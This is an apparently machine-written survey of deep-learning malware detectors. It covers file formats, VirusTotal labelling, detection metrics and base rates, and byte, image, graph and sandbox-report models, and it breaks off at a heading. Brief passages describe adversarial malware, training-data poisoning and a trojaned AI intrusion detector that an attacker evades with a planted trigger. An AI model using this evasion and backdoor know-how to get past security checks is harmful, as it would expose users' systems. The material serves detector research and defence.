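# Deep-learning detection of malware and trojans: accuracy, generalisation and evasion

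## Malware, trojans and how a detector is scored

Malware is software written to harm the user or the system it runs on. A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or harmless, ideally before they run. For a long time, antivirus products did this mainly with signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malicious files. Signatures work poorly on programs analysts have not yet examined, so vendors and researchers have added machine learning models, which are trained on a large collection of labelled files and then classify new ones. Many of these models are now deep neural networks, which have many layers and can learn directly from raw data such as the bytes of a file.

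The word "trojan" has two meanings in this field. The older meaning is malware that poses as, or hides inside, a legitimate program. Unlike a virus, it generally does not copy itself into other files and relies on a user to install it. These trojans are so common that detecting them is, in practice, the same task as detecting malware. For *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps from security experts' reports. Two types alone, trojans that target banking apps and trojans that spy on the user, made up 68% of these apps.

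Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the word for a neural network that behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then does what an attacker wants. Such a network is also called a trojaned or backdoored model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on the problem from 2020. The programme's closing account, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trojans that stay dormant through ordinary testing. In one of its examples, an attacker turns an AI intrusion detector into a trojaned model by poisoning its training data, and can then get past it by putting the trigger into malicious traffic. In both malware detection and trojaned-model detection, a classifier must separate clean items from malicious ones while somebody works to defeat it,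 and researchers report the results with the same few scores.

### What a detector examines

Most research on malware detection concerns Windows programs, which use a format called Portable Executable (PE). *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the format's parts in order. A PE file opens with a small header and program for DOS, the predecessor of Windows, which remain only for compatibility. Next come the PE header, which holds metadata about the program, and the "optional" header, which despite its name holds information Windows needs to load and start the program. A section table follows, and then the sections themselves, which hold the program's content, such as the compiled code in ".text". A file can also have unused space between sections and extra bytes after the last one. Windows can run the program whatever these spare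 bytes contain, but a detector that takes the whole file as input processes them too, and much of the work on evasion builds on this difference.

There are three main ways to judge such a file. Signature matching compares it with a blocklist of byte patterns from known malware, and often also with an allowlist of fingerprints of known harmless files. Static analysis examines the file without running it, using header fields, text strings, the system functions that the program calls, or the raw bytes. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated and instrumented machine, and judges the program by the system functions it called, the files it changed and the network addresses it contacted. This can expose behaviour that the file conceals, such as code unpacked only in memory. But sandboxes impose strict time limits, and some malware withholds its harmful actions when it detects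 a sandbox.

Ponte and colleagues report that signature matching takes hundredths of a second per file, a static model takes fractions of a second and dynamic analysis takes several seconds. Commercial products therefore usually seem to run the methods in order from fastest to slowest, although vendors disclose little about their designs. A file that matches a signature is classified at once, and only the rest go on to the static model. That model can use two cut-offs. Files that score below the lower cut-off pass as harmless, files above the upper one count as malicious, and those in between go to the sandbox.

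### From labelled files to a verdict

The machine-learning parts of such a chain learn by supervised training. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages, in which developers collect files, extract features from them, train a model and deploy it. The features are numbers that describe a file. They range from a yes-or-no value, such as whether an app requests permission to read text messages, to a graph of which functions call which others. The model turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters so that files labelled malicious get scores near 1 and files labelled harmless get scores near 0.

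After training, developers choose a threshold, and the detector labels any file that scores above it as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. The score can be read as a probability only if the new files resemble the training files. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv, a well-known neural network that works on raw bytes, and ran it on harmless Windows programs built with a set of developer tools not represented in the training data. MalConv gave 18% of these programs a score above 0.999.

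### Where the labels come from

Training and testing a detector both require files labelled as malicious or benign. Careful manual analysis is slow and expensive, so most researchers take their labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs each submitted file through many antivirus products. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the site uses more than 70 of these scanners, or "engines", and reports each one's verdict. It does not combine the verdicts into a single answer, as *MH-1M* (2025), a description of a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, points out. Some engines flag files more readily than others, so whoever builds a dataset has to decide how many engines must flag a file before it counts as malware. A higher threshold makes the malicious labels more trustworthy but misses more real malware.

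Researchers have often made this choice without much justification. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 93 papers that described how they used VirusTotal. Of these, 82 counted votes, and 50 called a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it. Zhu and colleagues also took 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal in August 2018 and had the engines rescan them every day for about a year. Individual verdicts changed some 2.6 million times, and more than half of these changes occurred when an engine switched its verdict and soon switched back. Under the one-vote rule, 41.6% of the files counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others, compared with only 3.1% under a two-vote rule. The share rose again at very high thresholds, reaching 30.2% at 40 votes.

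A stable label can still be wrong. Agreement among engines is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten matching verdicts may reflect only a few independent judgements. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with highly correlated or even identical verdicts, and engines whose verdicts very probably followed those of others. This is unsurprising, since VirusTotal shares its results with the antivirus companies, which use them to improve their products.

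Bai and colleagues compared expert reports with two automatic tools that merge the engines' outputs into one family name for each piece of malware (a family is a group of related programs). On 25.38% of the samples that both tools could name, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the experts. Classifiers that reached over 96% accuracy with expert labels fell to about 60% when they were trained on engine-derived labels and tested against the experts' labels. Naming a family is harder than deciding whether a file is malicious, so these error rates do not carry over to ordinary detection, but a detector trained on the engines' consensus probably learns their mistakes too.

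Labels also take time to become reliable. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues studied a year of VirusTotal reports and found 600,000 files that no engine flagged on the first scan but at least four engines flagged later. The median delay was 7 days and the mean was 23.8. A dataset labelled on the day of collection will therefore list as harmless some of the new malware that a learned detector is supposed to catch.

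Recent datasets try to deal with these problems. For *EMBER2024*, a collection of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a file malicious only if at least five engines with no known business ties to each other flagged it, and harmless only if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded all other files. This gives cleaner labels, but the files on which engines disagree are likely to be among the hardest to classify, so a test without them is probably somewhat easier than real use.

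### What the scores measure

A test compares the detector's verdicts with the labels on files held back from training. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the simplest result to report but often the least useful, because it depends heavily on the mix of malicious and benign files. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

Two rates keep the two kinds of error apart. The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. Neither depends on how common malware is in the test. Precision does: it is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, or in other words the chance that a given alarm is right. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the share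 of all files that are malicious (the base rate), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times d}{\text{precision} + d}$$

All of these measures describe a detector at one threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the ROC AUC. The ROC AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall AUC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. It is a much harsher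 measure when malware is rare, because guessing scores only the base rate.

ROC AUC can mislead because most of the area comes from thresholds that nobody would use. In Canale's test on programs built with unfamiliar tools, MalConv still had an AUC of 0.958 but detected no malware at false positive rates of 1% and below. So many harmless files had scores near the maximum that a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed all the malware.

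### Why rare malware makes false alarms costly

Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate scans a million files, 1,000 of which are malicious. It flags 950 malicious files but also 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. The table shows the results at lower false positive rates, with the detection rate held at 95%, and how the same detector would score on a test set that is half malware.

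| False positive rate | False alarms per million files | Alarms that are right, 1 in 1,000 malicious | F1, 1 in 1,000 malicious | Alarms that are right, half malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% | 0.16 | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% | 0.64 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90% | 0.93 | 99.99% |

The three rows are almost the same on the half-malicious test set, but in use the differences between them determine whether analysts can rely on the tool or will learn to ignore it.

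Laboratory test sets tend to resemble the last column. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) tested a neural network called MalwareFormer on 17,211 malicious and 13,022 harmless files. The network detected 98.6% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.94%, so more than 98% of its alarms were right. A test set that is 57% malware is hardly realistic, though the paper takes this result as a sign of reliability under "realistic class distributions". If one file in a thousand were malicious, about 5% of the alarms would be right at the same detection and false positive rates.

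The proportion of files that are malicious depends on where the files are collected. About half of those submitted to VirusTotal are malicious by the engines' verdicts, since people mostly submit files they already suspect. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared this with data from the Windows computers of a large security company's customers. The data covered 686.5 million different files in one month, and the company's antivirus raised alerts on 1.9 million, or about 0.3%. The true share is presumably higher, because this counts only the malware that the product caught. At a base rate of 0.3% and a 1% false positive rate, about 21% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct, rather than 9%. This figure changes again in a layered product, where allowlists and blocklists remove many known files before the model scores the rest.

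The effect has been measured as well as calculated. *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (2024) describes a model that detects disguised text commands, a common sign of an attack. It did very well on its test set. The researchers then ran it on three days of real activity, in which they estimated that about one command in 300,000 was relevant, and checked every alert by hand. Of 769 alerts, 38 involved malicious commands. Another 148 involved commands that were disguised but harmless, so the model correctly detected them, but the alerts would not have helped a security team. The other 583 were mistakes.

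Even with a well-chosen threshold, a detector's false positive rate may change over time. When Canale set a threshold for a rate of 0.1%, the actual rate in later months ranged from 0.05% to 0.62%. In the worked example, the share of correct alarms would be 66% at the lowest of these rates and 13% at the highest. Because people have to investigate the alarms, Canale judges whole security systems by the share of attacks they find with no more than ten false positives a day. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate at which the researchers measured it, and few studies of malware detectors report anything like Canale's measure.

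### How an adversary can act

These scores also assume that nobody has designed the files to evade the detector. Malware authors often do this. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that they upload their programs to VirusTotal during development and revise them until no engine flags them. A malicious file that an adversary has altered so that it still works but is classified as harmless is called adversarial malware. An adversary can also corrupt the detector's training data, which is called poisoning, either to make the detector worse in general or to plant a trigger in the model.

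An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the detector's internals and can calculate which changes will lower the score the most. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs and must work by trial and error, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it carries over. He et al. add a middle case, in which the attacker knows, for instance, which features the detector uses but not the model or its training data. They judge that real attackers usually know none of these things and cannot query a detector without limit, because each query costs money and raises the risk of exposure.

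## Neural networks that read a program without running it

A static detector has to turn a file of almost any length into one score. Neural networks usually need an input of fixed size, so every design condenses the file in some way, and information lost at this step cannot affect the score. In the oldest designs, people choose what to measure and the model learns only how to weight each measurement. Newer designs leave more of that choice to training, which takes far more computing and has not clearly produced better detectors.

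### Features chosen by experts

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) defines the set of measurements that much later work on Windows programs uses. Its dataset covers 1.1 million files. Copyright law often prevents researchers from sharing harmless programs, so Anderson and Roth released measurements of the files instead, with code that extracts the same measurements from any other PE file.

Five of the eight groups of features come from parsing the file. They cover general facts such as its size, the header fields, the functions it imports from Windows libraries, the functions it exports, and the name, size and entropy of each section. The other three groups ignore the format. One counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and another summarises the readable text, including how many strings look like web addresses or registry keys. The last relates byte values to entropy,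 a measure of how random a stretch of data looks:

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of bytes in the stretch with value $b$. $H$ is 0 if all the bytes are identical and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8. Entropy helps detect malware because malware authors often use packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program and attach a small routine, the stub, that restores the original in memory at launch. Plenty of harmless software is packed too, so high entropy is only a hint.

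Function names are harder to turn into numbers because any number of different names may occur. Anderson and Roth use feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each name to one of 1,024 bins, and the model receives the bins instead of the names. The input then has the same length whatever the program imports, but unrelated names sometimes share a bin, and the model cannot tell them apart.

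Version 1 of the features has 2,351 numbers per file. Version 2 added the data directories, which record the location and size of tables such as the import list. This brought the total to 2,381, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). Version 3, which Joyce and colleagues introduced with EMBER2024, has 2,568. Its additions include the old DOS header, details of the digital signature, traces of the tools that built the program, and 88 features for the errors and warnings that a badly formed file triggers in parsing software. Non-PE files, such as Android apps and PDFs, have values only in the first 696 positions.

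Two kinds of model commonly turn such a list into a score. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether the file exceeds a certain size, and the results lead to a number that raises or lowers the score. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. A feed-forward network instead passes the whole list through several layers:

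$$\mathbf{y}^{(l)} = F\left(W^{(l)}\,\mathbf{y}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(l)}\right)$$

The first input, $\mathbf{y}^{(0)}$, is the feature list. Each layer $l$ forms weighted sums of its inputs, using learned weights $W^{(l)}$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}^{(l)}$, and applies a nonlinear function $F$ to each sum. In the last layer, $F$ is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because a network adds features together, a file size in the millions can outweigh a section count of five unless the developer rescales them first. Decision trees do not have this problem because they compare each feature separately with a cut-off.

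Saxe and Berlin (2015), of the security company Invincea, described an early deep network of this kind in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*. They condensed each file into four groups of 256 numbers, which described its imports, readable strings, header fields, and byte values combined with entropy. EMBER later adopted the last of these features. They took logarithms to bring the 1,024 numbers into similar ranges and fed them into a network with layers of 1,024 units. During training, they used dropout, which switches off a random subset of the units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

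Saxe and Berlin also converted the network's output $s$ into an estimate of the probability that the file is malicious, given an assumed base rate $r$:

$$P(\text{malware}\mid s) = \frac{r\,p(s\mid\text{malware})}{r\,p(s\mid\text{malware}) + (1-r)\,p(s\mid\text{harmless})}$$

The two densities $p$ describe how often malicious and harmless test files score near $s$. The formula gives precision at a single score instead of over all scores above a threshold.

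In repeated tests on 431,926 files, 81% of them malicious, the system trained on a random three quarters of the files and detected 95.2% of the malware in the rest, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It detected 86.7% using the header fields alone and only 22.8% using the imports alone. Customers' computers each ran about five previously unseen programs a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% meant around five false alarms a day per thousand computers.

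The random split overstates the detector's accuracy. As Saxe and Berlin point out, most distinct malware files are automatically generated variants of the same programs, so the training set contained close variants of many test files. When they trained on files compiled before 31 July 2014 and tested on later ones, the detection rate at the same false positive rate fell to 67.7%.

Well-chosen features do not make up for unsuitable training data either. Anderson and Roth tested the Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool that applies a decision tree to seven header features. Its developers had trained it on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 harmless ones, most of which were Windows components. On the EMBER test set, it flagged 53% of the harmless programs as malicious. Other researchers had suspected that the tool was separating Windows components from everything else. This result fits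 that suspicion, although Anderson and Roth note that outdated training data could also explain it.

### Raw bytes

Designing a feature list takes expertise, and the list leaves out anything its designers did not think of. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, therefore built MalConv to learn directly from a program's bytes. The main obstacle was length, since a program can easily be two million bytes long, far more than networks for text or images normally handle. Batch normalisation, a standard technique for making deep networks easier to train, also seemed to hinder learning on this kind of data.

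MalConv reads about the first two million bytes of a file. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) explains that shorter files are padded to this length and that the network ignores anything beyond it. The network then replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, called its embedding, because the byte's numerical value means little. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for instance, bytes 116 and 117 stand for opposite instructions, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal". Training can place the embeddings of two bytes close together or far apart, depending on what helps detection.

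Next comes a gated convolution. A convolutional filter multiplies the embeddings in a short stretch of the file by learned weights and adds up the results, so its output is high where the stretch resembles a pattern that it has learned. It then moves along and repeats this for the next stretch. MalConv has 128 pairs of such filters, each covering about 500 bytes at a time. For pair $j$ at stretch $t$, the network multiplies the output of one filter, $a$, by the sigmoid of the other's, $b$:

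$$g_{t,j} = a_{t,j}\,\sigma(b_{t,j})$$

Since the sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, the second filter works as a gate that passes or suppresses the output of the first. These filters contain nearly all of the network's parameters. Each has 500 × 8 = 4,000 weights, so the 256 filters have about 1.02 million, consistent with the total of roughly a million that Anderson and Roth report.

Global max-pooling then keeps only the highest value that each pair reaches anywhere in the file:

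$$m_j = \max_t\, g_{t,j}$$

The 128 values of $m_j$ pass through a small feed-forward layer, and a final unit turns them into the score.

Max-pooling makes it practical to process whole files. A file of two million bytes has about 4,000 stretches, which give about 512,000 filter outputs. Connecting all of these outputs to a layer of 128 units would take 65 million weights, while connecting only the 128 maxima takes about 16,000, however long the file is. Max-pooling also helps training, because only the stretch with the highest value influences $m_j$. The correction that the algorithm computes after each error therefore involves at most 128 stretches and is zero for all the others.

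MalConv's pooling discards most information about how the file fits together. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) notes that it ignores structure and location. A pattern produces the same value whether it occurs once or a thousand times, and the order of the patterns and the distances between them are lost. MalConv processes nearly the whole file, but its verdict depends on at most 128 short pieces of it.

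Anderson and Roth directly compared neural networks with models that use engineered features. They trained both on the same 600,000 labelled files and tested them on 200,000 files from the last two months of 2017, all later than the training files.

| Model | ROC AUC | Detection at 0.1% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.9991 | 93.0% | 98.2% | 3 hours, after 20 hours of feature conversion on a laptop |
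| MalConv on raw bytes | 0.9982 | 92.2% | 97.3% | 10 days on two graphics processors |

The trees did slightly better with default settings and fewer than 10,000 parameters. More than 40 antivirus engines had flagged each malicious file, and none had flagged any of the harmless ones. This test therefore left out disputed files, as the one in EMBER2024 did. Anderson and Roth themselves call the dataset relatively "easy".

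A later version, MalConv2, removes the limit on input length. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (2020) uses the fact that training depends only on the stretches of a file where a filter reaches its maximum. MalConv2 goes through the file in pieces, records where each maximum occurs and discards the rest, then repeats the full calculation for those stretches alone. According to *Malformer* (2026), a paper on a transformer-based detector, this cut memory use by a factor of up to 116 and training time by a factor of up to 25.8, and allowed inputs of more than 100 million bytes.

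The savings made it possible to take context into account. Encryption functions are a common sign of ransomware, for example, but much less suspicious in a program that never accesses the file system. MalConv's filters cannot adjust for this because each one processes 500 bytes in isolation, and only the small layer after the pooling can combine their outputs. MalConv2 adds a second network that summarises the whole file in one vector, which strengthens or weakens each filter's output before the pooling. *Malformer* reports that accuracy on the 2018 edition of EMBER rose from 91.27% to 93.29% and ROC AUC from 0.972 to 0.980. Both AUCs are well below MalConv's 0.998 on the first edition, which shows how much a score depends on the choice of files.

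Other researchers instead shortened the input, which leaves more computing for additional layers. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 detectors, describes the best-known byte networks as follows.

| Network | Bytes processed | Main layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2,000,000 | One gated convolution, global max-pooling | 1,067,529 |
| AvastConv | 512,000 | Four convolutions, global average pooling | 904,697 |
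| NGramConv | 512,000 | One convolution with short filters, global max-pooling | 17,957 |
| BBDnn | 102,400 | Five convolutions, global max- and average pooling | 895,275 |

AvastConv and BBDnn pool between layers, which shortens the sequence so that later filters respond to combinations of patterns over longer stretches. Average pooling also preserves some information about how common a pattern is, but a rare pattern in a large file has little effect on the average. NGramConv has under 2% of MalConv's parameters but came within 0.01 of its F1 on test files from the training period.

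If the input is shortened, the network cannot use anything after the cut-off. The loss may be small for ordinary files, though this is uncertain. When *Bytes to Threats* increased MalwareFormer's input from the first 50,000 bytes of each program to up to 200,000, accuracy rose only from 98.13% to 98.48%. The start of a PE file contains the headers, which were the most informative group of features in Saxe and Berlin's experiment.

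### Programs as grey-scale images

Another approach uses image-recognition networks. The developer treats each byte as the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and arranges the bytes in rows to make a picture. A standard image classifier then learns to separate pictures of malware from those of harmless programs. The version in *EXE-Bench* uses ResNet18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters, on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Such a picture has 65,536 pixels, so a one-megabyte file has to shrink to a sixteenth of its size or lose most of its content.

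Representing a program's bytes as pixels lets a detector use image networks, which are mature and easy to obtain. But these networks use two-dimensional filters, which suit photographs because a pixel and the one below it usually belong to the same object. Programs lack this property. In a program image 256 pixels wide, the pixel below a given byte is the byte 256 places later, which may belong to a different instruction or even a different section. A different row width would put a different byte there. Inserting a single byte near the start shifts everything after it by one pixel and moves the last pixel of each row to the start of the next.

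Brightness is also misleading, because the two opposite jump instructions mentioned above would be almost the same shade of grey. MalConv's embedding can represent them differently. Raff and colleagues argued against malware images for reasons like this in an appendix to their paper. An image network can still score well on test files that resemble its training files, since textures differ between, for example, packed data and ordinary code. ResNet18 reached an F1 of 0.97 on such files, but Ponte and colleagues advise against image classifiers because they did badly on most of the benchmark's other measures.

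### Android apps as sets of strings

An Android app declares much of what it does in readable form. Drebin, a feature extractor used in a large share of Android research, collects nine types of strings, such as requested permissions, the names of system functions the app calls, and network addresses. The order of the strings carries no information, so Drebin represents each app as a set. The original Drebin detector applies a linear model to this set, while DeepDrebin uses a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 200 units.

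Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, show what such a network actually computes. Before training, the developer fixes a vocabulary $V$ of strings from the training apps. Each app then becomes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with one position per vocabulary string, containing 1 if the app has the string and 0 if not. The first layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W_1$. Multiplying a matrix by a vector of zeros and ones just adds up the columns where the vector has a 1, so for an app with the set of strings $S$,

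$$W_1\mathbf{x} = \sum_{s \in V \cap S} \mathbf{c}_s$$

in which $\mathbf{c}_s$ stands for the column that belongs to string $s$. If the vocabulary has three strings and an app contains the first and third, the result is the first column plus the third. Training therefore gives each string a vector of its own, 200 numbers long in DeepDrebin, and the first layer sums the vectors of the strings present. In the linear detector each vector is a single number, and the sum, plus a constant, is already the score. Because the contributions add up, strings typical of harmless apps can offset strings typical of malware, which attackers exploit.

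The sum runs only over strings in both $S$ and $V$, so a string missing from the vocabulary does not affect the score. Malware that contacts a server whose address is not in the vocabulary therefore gets the same score as it would without that address.

DeepDrebin originally used all 545,333 strings in its dataset, which implies about 109 million weights in the first layer. Later detectors mostly keep around 10,000 strings, chosen for instance by their weight in a linear model. Herzog and colleagues measured what this leaves out, using 224,965 Google Play apps spanning four years. They found that 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. The 10,000-string vocabulary covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% afterwards. This small drop suggests that most of the loss comes from the limited vocabulary rather than the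 passage of time. Many of the omitted strings are presumably names that occur in a single app and would not help a detector.

Feature hashing, as used in EMBER, assigns each new string to an input bin. The model learned that bin's weight from whichever strings in the training data fell there, so the new string affects the prediction based on strings that may be unrelated to it. MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' detector, instead uses a general text encoder, which can produce a vector for any string from its wording.

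### Transformers, code graphs and lists of imports

Most recent static designs are meant to recover relationships that pooling and summing discard. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do this with attention. For each position in the input, the network computes how relevant every other position is and then averages their contents, weighted by relevance. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length, so 50,000 bytes give 2.5 billion pairs and MalConv's two million bytes would give 4 trillion.

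MalwareFormer first shortens a program's byte sequence with a convolution. Twelve transformer layers then compare positions only within limited windows. Six of these layers also merge neighbouring positions, so later windows cover more of the file. The network then averages the values at the remaining positions and computes the score from the result. Its developers started from a model already trained on the bytes of TIFF image files, which also contain headers, compressed blocks and padding. The network learned faster than one trained from scratch.

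On test files from a public collection of 201,549 programs, MalwareFormer reached 98.35% accuracy, against 97.98% for AvastConv and 95.71% for MalConv. *Bytes to Threats* attributes this lead to MalwareFormer's ability to relate distant parts of a file, but the evidence is weak. All three networks received only the first 50,000 bytes of each file, a fortieth of what MalConv was designed for. AvastConv had a slightly higher ROC AUC than MalwareFormer. Elsewhere, the paper gives MalwareFormer's accuracy at this input length as 98.13%, and the difference of 0.22 percentage points is more than half of its lead over AvastConv.

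Among the 5,011 test files whose first 50,000 bytes had an entropy above 7, MalwareFormer missed 0.08% of the malware but flagged 14.24% of the harmless programs. Accuracy in this group was still 99.06% because, judging from these error rates, only about 300 of the files were harmless. The network had apparently learned to treat packed or compressed content as a sign of malware. That rule works well on this collection but would cause false alarms for people who use compressed installers.

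Graph networks use a program's disassembled code. A disassembler translates the bytes back into machine instructions, and the developer builds a graph from them in which, for example, each function is a node and each call between functions is a link. The network gives every node a vector that describes its instructions, then repeatedly updates each vector using those of the neighbouring nodes. After a few rounds, a function's vector also reflects the functions it calls and those that call it, and the network pools all the vectors into a score. This captures relationships that a 500-byte filter cannot. However, disassembly requires heavy tools such as IDA Pro or Ghidra and can fail, and *EXE-Bench* left out models that depend on it to save processing time. If a program is packed, the graph mostly describes the stub. MFGraph, a 2024 design, avoids disassembly by linking ordinary static features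 to each other.

Using only the list of imported functions takes less computation. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) takes up to 512 function names in the order the import table lists them. Each name from a vocabulary of 10,000 gets an embedding of 128 numbers. Convolutional filters that span three, five or seven names detect informative combinations, and two further convolutions, pooling and a small classifier produce the score. The paper refers to API sequences (APIs are the functions that Windows offers to programs), but the order comes from a table in the file, so it gives little indication of when, or even whether, the program calls each function.

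The network achieved 95.35% accuracy with an apparently random 80/20 split of 190,364 files. Brahimi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.0%, but they divide the false alarms by all test files. As a share of harmless files, the rate is 4.0%. The detection rate was 94.7% on this test and 89.1% on 5,647 malicious files from another source.

They also trained a transformer on the same lists, which was slightly less accurate (95.04%) and took 1.39 milliseconds per file instead of 0.56. The difference in speed would hardly matter in practice, because reading and parsing the file takes about 50 milliseconds. The comparison suggests that attention adds little when the input is a short list of names in a fairly arbitrary order.

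Packing hides the import list too, since the packed file usually lists only the few functions that the stub needs. Brahimi and colleagues measured the effect by taking 106 malicious programs packed with UPX, a common packer, and unpacking them with the standard tool. The network detected about 97% of the unpacked versions and 92% of the packed ones. The drop was small, but UPX is an easy case because anyone can reverse it. The experiment also included no packed harmless programs, so the network may have recognised the stub and treated packing itself as a sign of malware, as MalwareFormer seems to do.

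## Neural networks that watch a program run

Some neural networks classify a record of what a program does when it runs, because packing can hide much of the program from a static detector. But a program's behaviour depends partly on the computer it runs on, so a detector trained in one environment may do badly in another.

### From a run to a record of events

A sandbox usually runs the program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows, while monitoring software logs its actions. An emulator needs less computing power because it imitates the parts of Windows that the program calls, without running Windows itself. Both produce a structured text report, often called a trace. It lists the program's API calls, often with their arguments and results, along with the files it created or changed, its changes to the registry (the Windows database of settings) and its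 network connections. Many reports also list mutexes, locks that stop two programs from using the same resource at once. Malware often creates one to avoid infecting the same computer twice.

The main argument for using behaviour is that code is easier to disguise than its effects. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), whose detector *Trident* uses language models to read sandbox reports, point out that packing and encryption change a file's static features but leave its behaviour intact. Behaviour is harder to change because the malware still has to achieve its purpose. Ransomware, for instance, has to encrypt the victim's files. Roedig, Murphy and Ryan found evidence for this in malicious shell scripts, short text programs that often target devices such as routers. Versions rewritten by AI could evade static analysis but behaved much the same when run.

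Running files is slow and often fails. Ponte and colleagues use a behavioural network as the last layer of a larger detector. Emulating each file took them about 8.1 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds to extract its static features, and only 78,084 of their 100,212 training files produced usable reports. Virtual machines give richer records than emulators but require considerably more resources.

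Estimates of how much malware tries to evade sandboxes vary widely, partly because researchers look for different techniques. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites a 2009 study that found evasion aimed at a particular sandbox in 0.03% of 901,294 files. Another study found checks for virtual machines in 81.4% of 883 files.

### Neurlux: the report as a document

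*Neurlux* (Jindal, Salls and colleagues, 2019) classifies the report with methods designed for ordinary text. It removes brackets and other special characters, splits the report into words and keeps the 10,000 most common ones. It converts each word into an embedding of 256 numbers, then uses convolutional filters to detect informative combinations of neighbouring words.

The next layer is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that goes through the sequence one word at a time in both directions and maintains a running summary. Its output for each word therefore also reflects the words before and after it. An attention layer then decides how much each word should count:

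$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{u})}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbf{u}_k \cdot \mathbf{u})}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\mathbf{h}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the LSTM's output for word $t$, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is a transformed version of it, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector the network learns. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1 and are largest for the words that best match $\mathbf{u}$. The sum $\mathbf{r}$ has the same length however many words there are. A second LSTM and attention layer combine sentences in a similar way, and the network computes its score from the result.

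Jindal and colleagues trained Neurlux and several competing models on a security company's sandbox reports for 42,000 programs, half of them malicious. They then tested the models on a different collection of programs, and on reports about the original programs from another sandbox, Cuckoo.

| Model | Accuracy, same collection and sandbox | Accuracy, new collection | Accuracy, new sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
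| Neurlux | 96.8% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Five networks combined, one per type of event | 98.0% | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| Network on the report's raw bytes | 91.4% | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| MalDy, based on word frequencies | 89.2% | 55% | 40% |

MalDy did worse on the second sandbox than guessing, which would give 50%. This is partly because the two sandboxes describe the same event differently. For example, one shortens the start of a registry path to "hkcu", while the other writes "hkey_current_user". The byte network also relied on file hashes and memory addresses, which change easily, whereas Neurlux gave most weight to file operations and API calls.

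Neurlux held up best, but in later tests it was not clearly better than a static detector. Saul and colleagues trained it on one month of sandbox reports and tested it on the following months. It detected 92.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.97%. Gradient-boosted trees on static features detected 93.6% at a false positive rate of 0.10%, about a tenth of Neurlux's.

### Nebula: cleaning, cutting and attention

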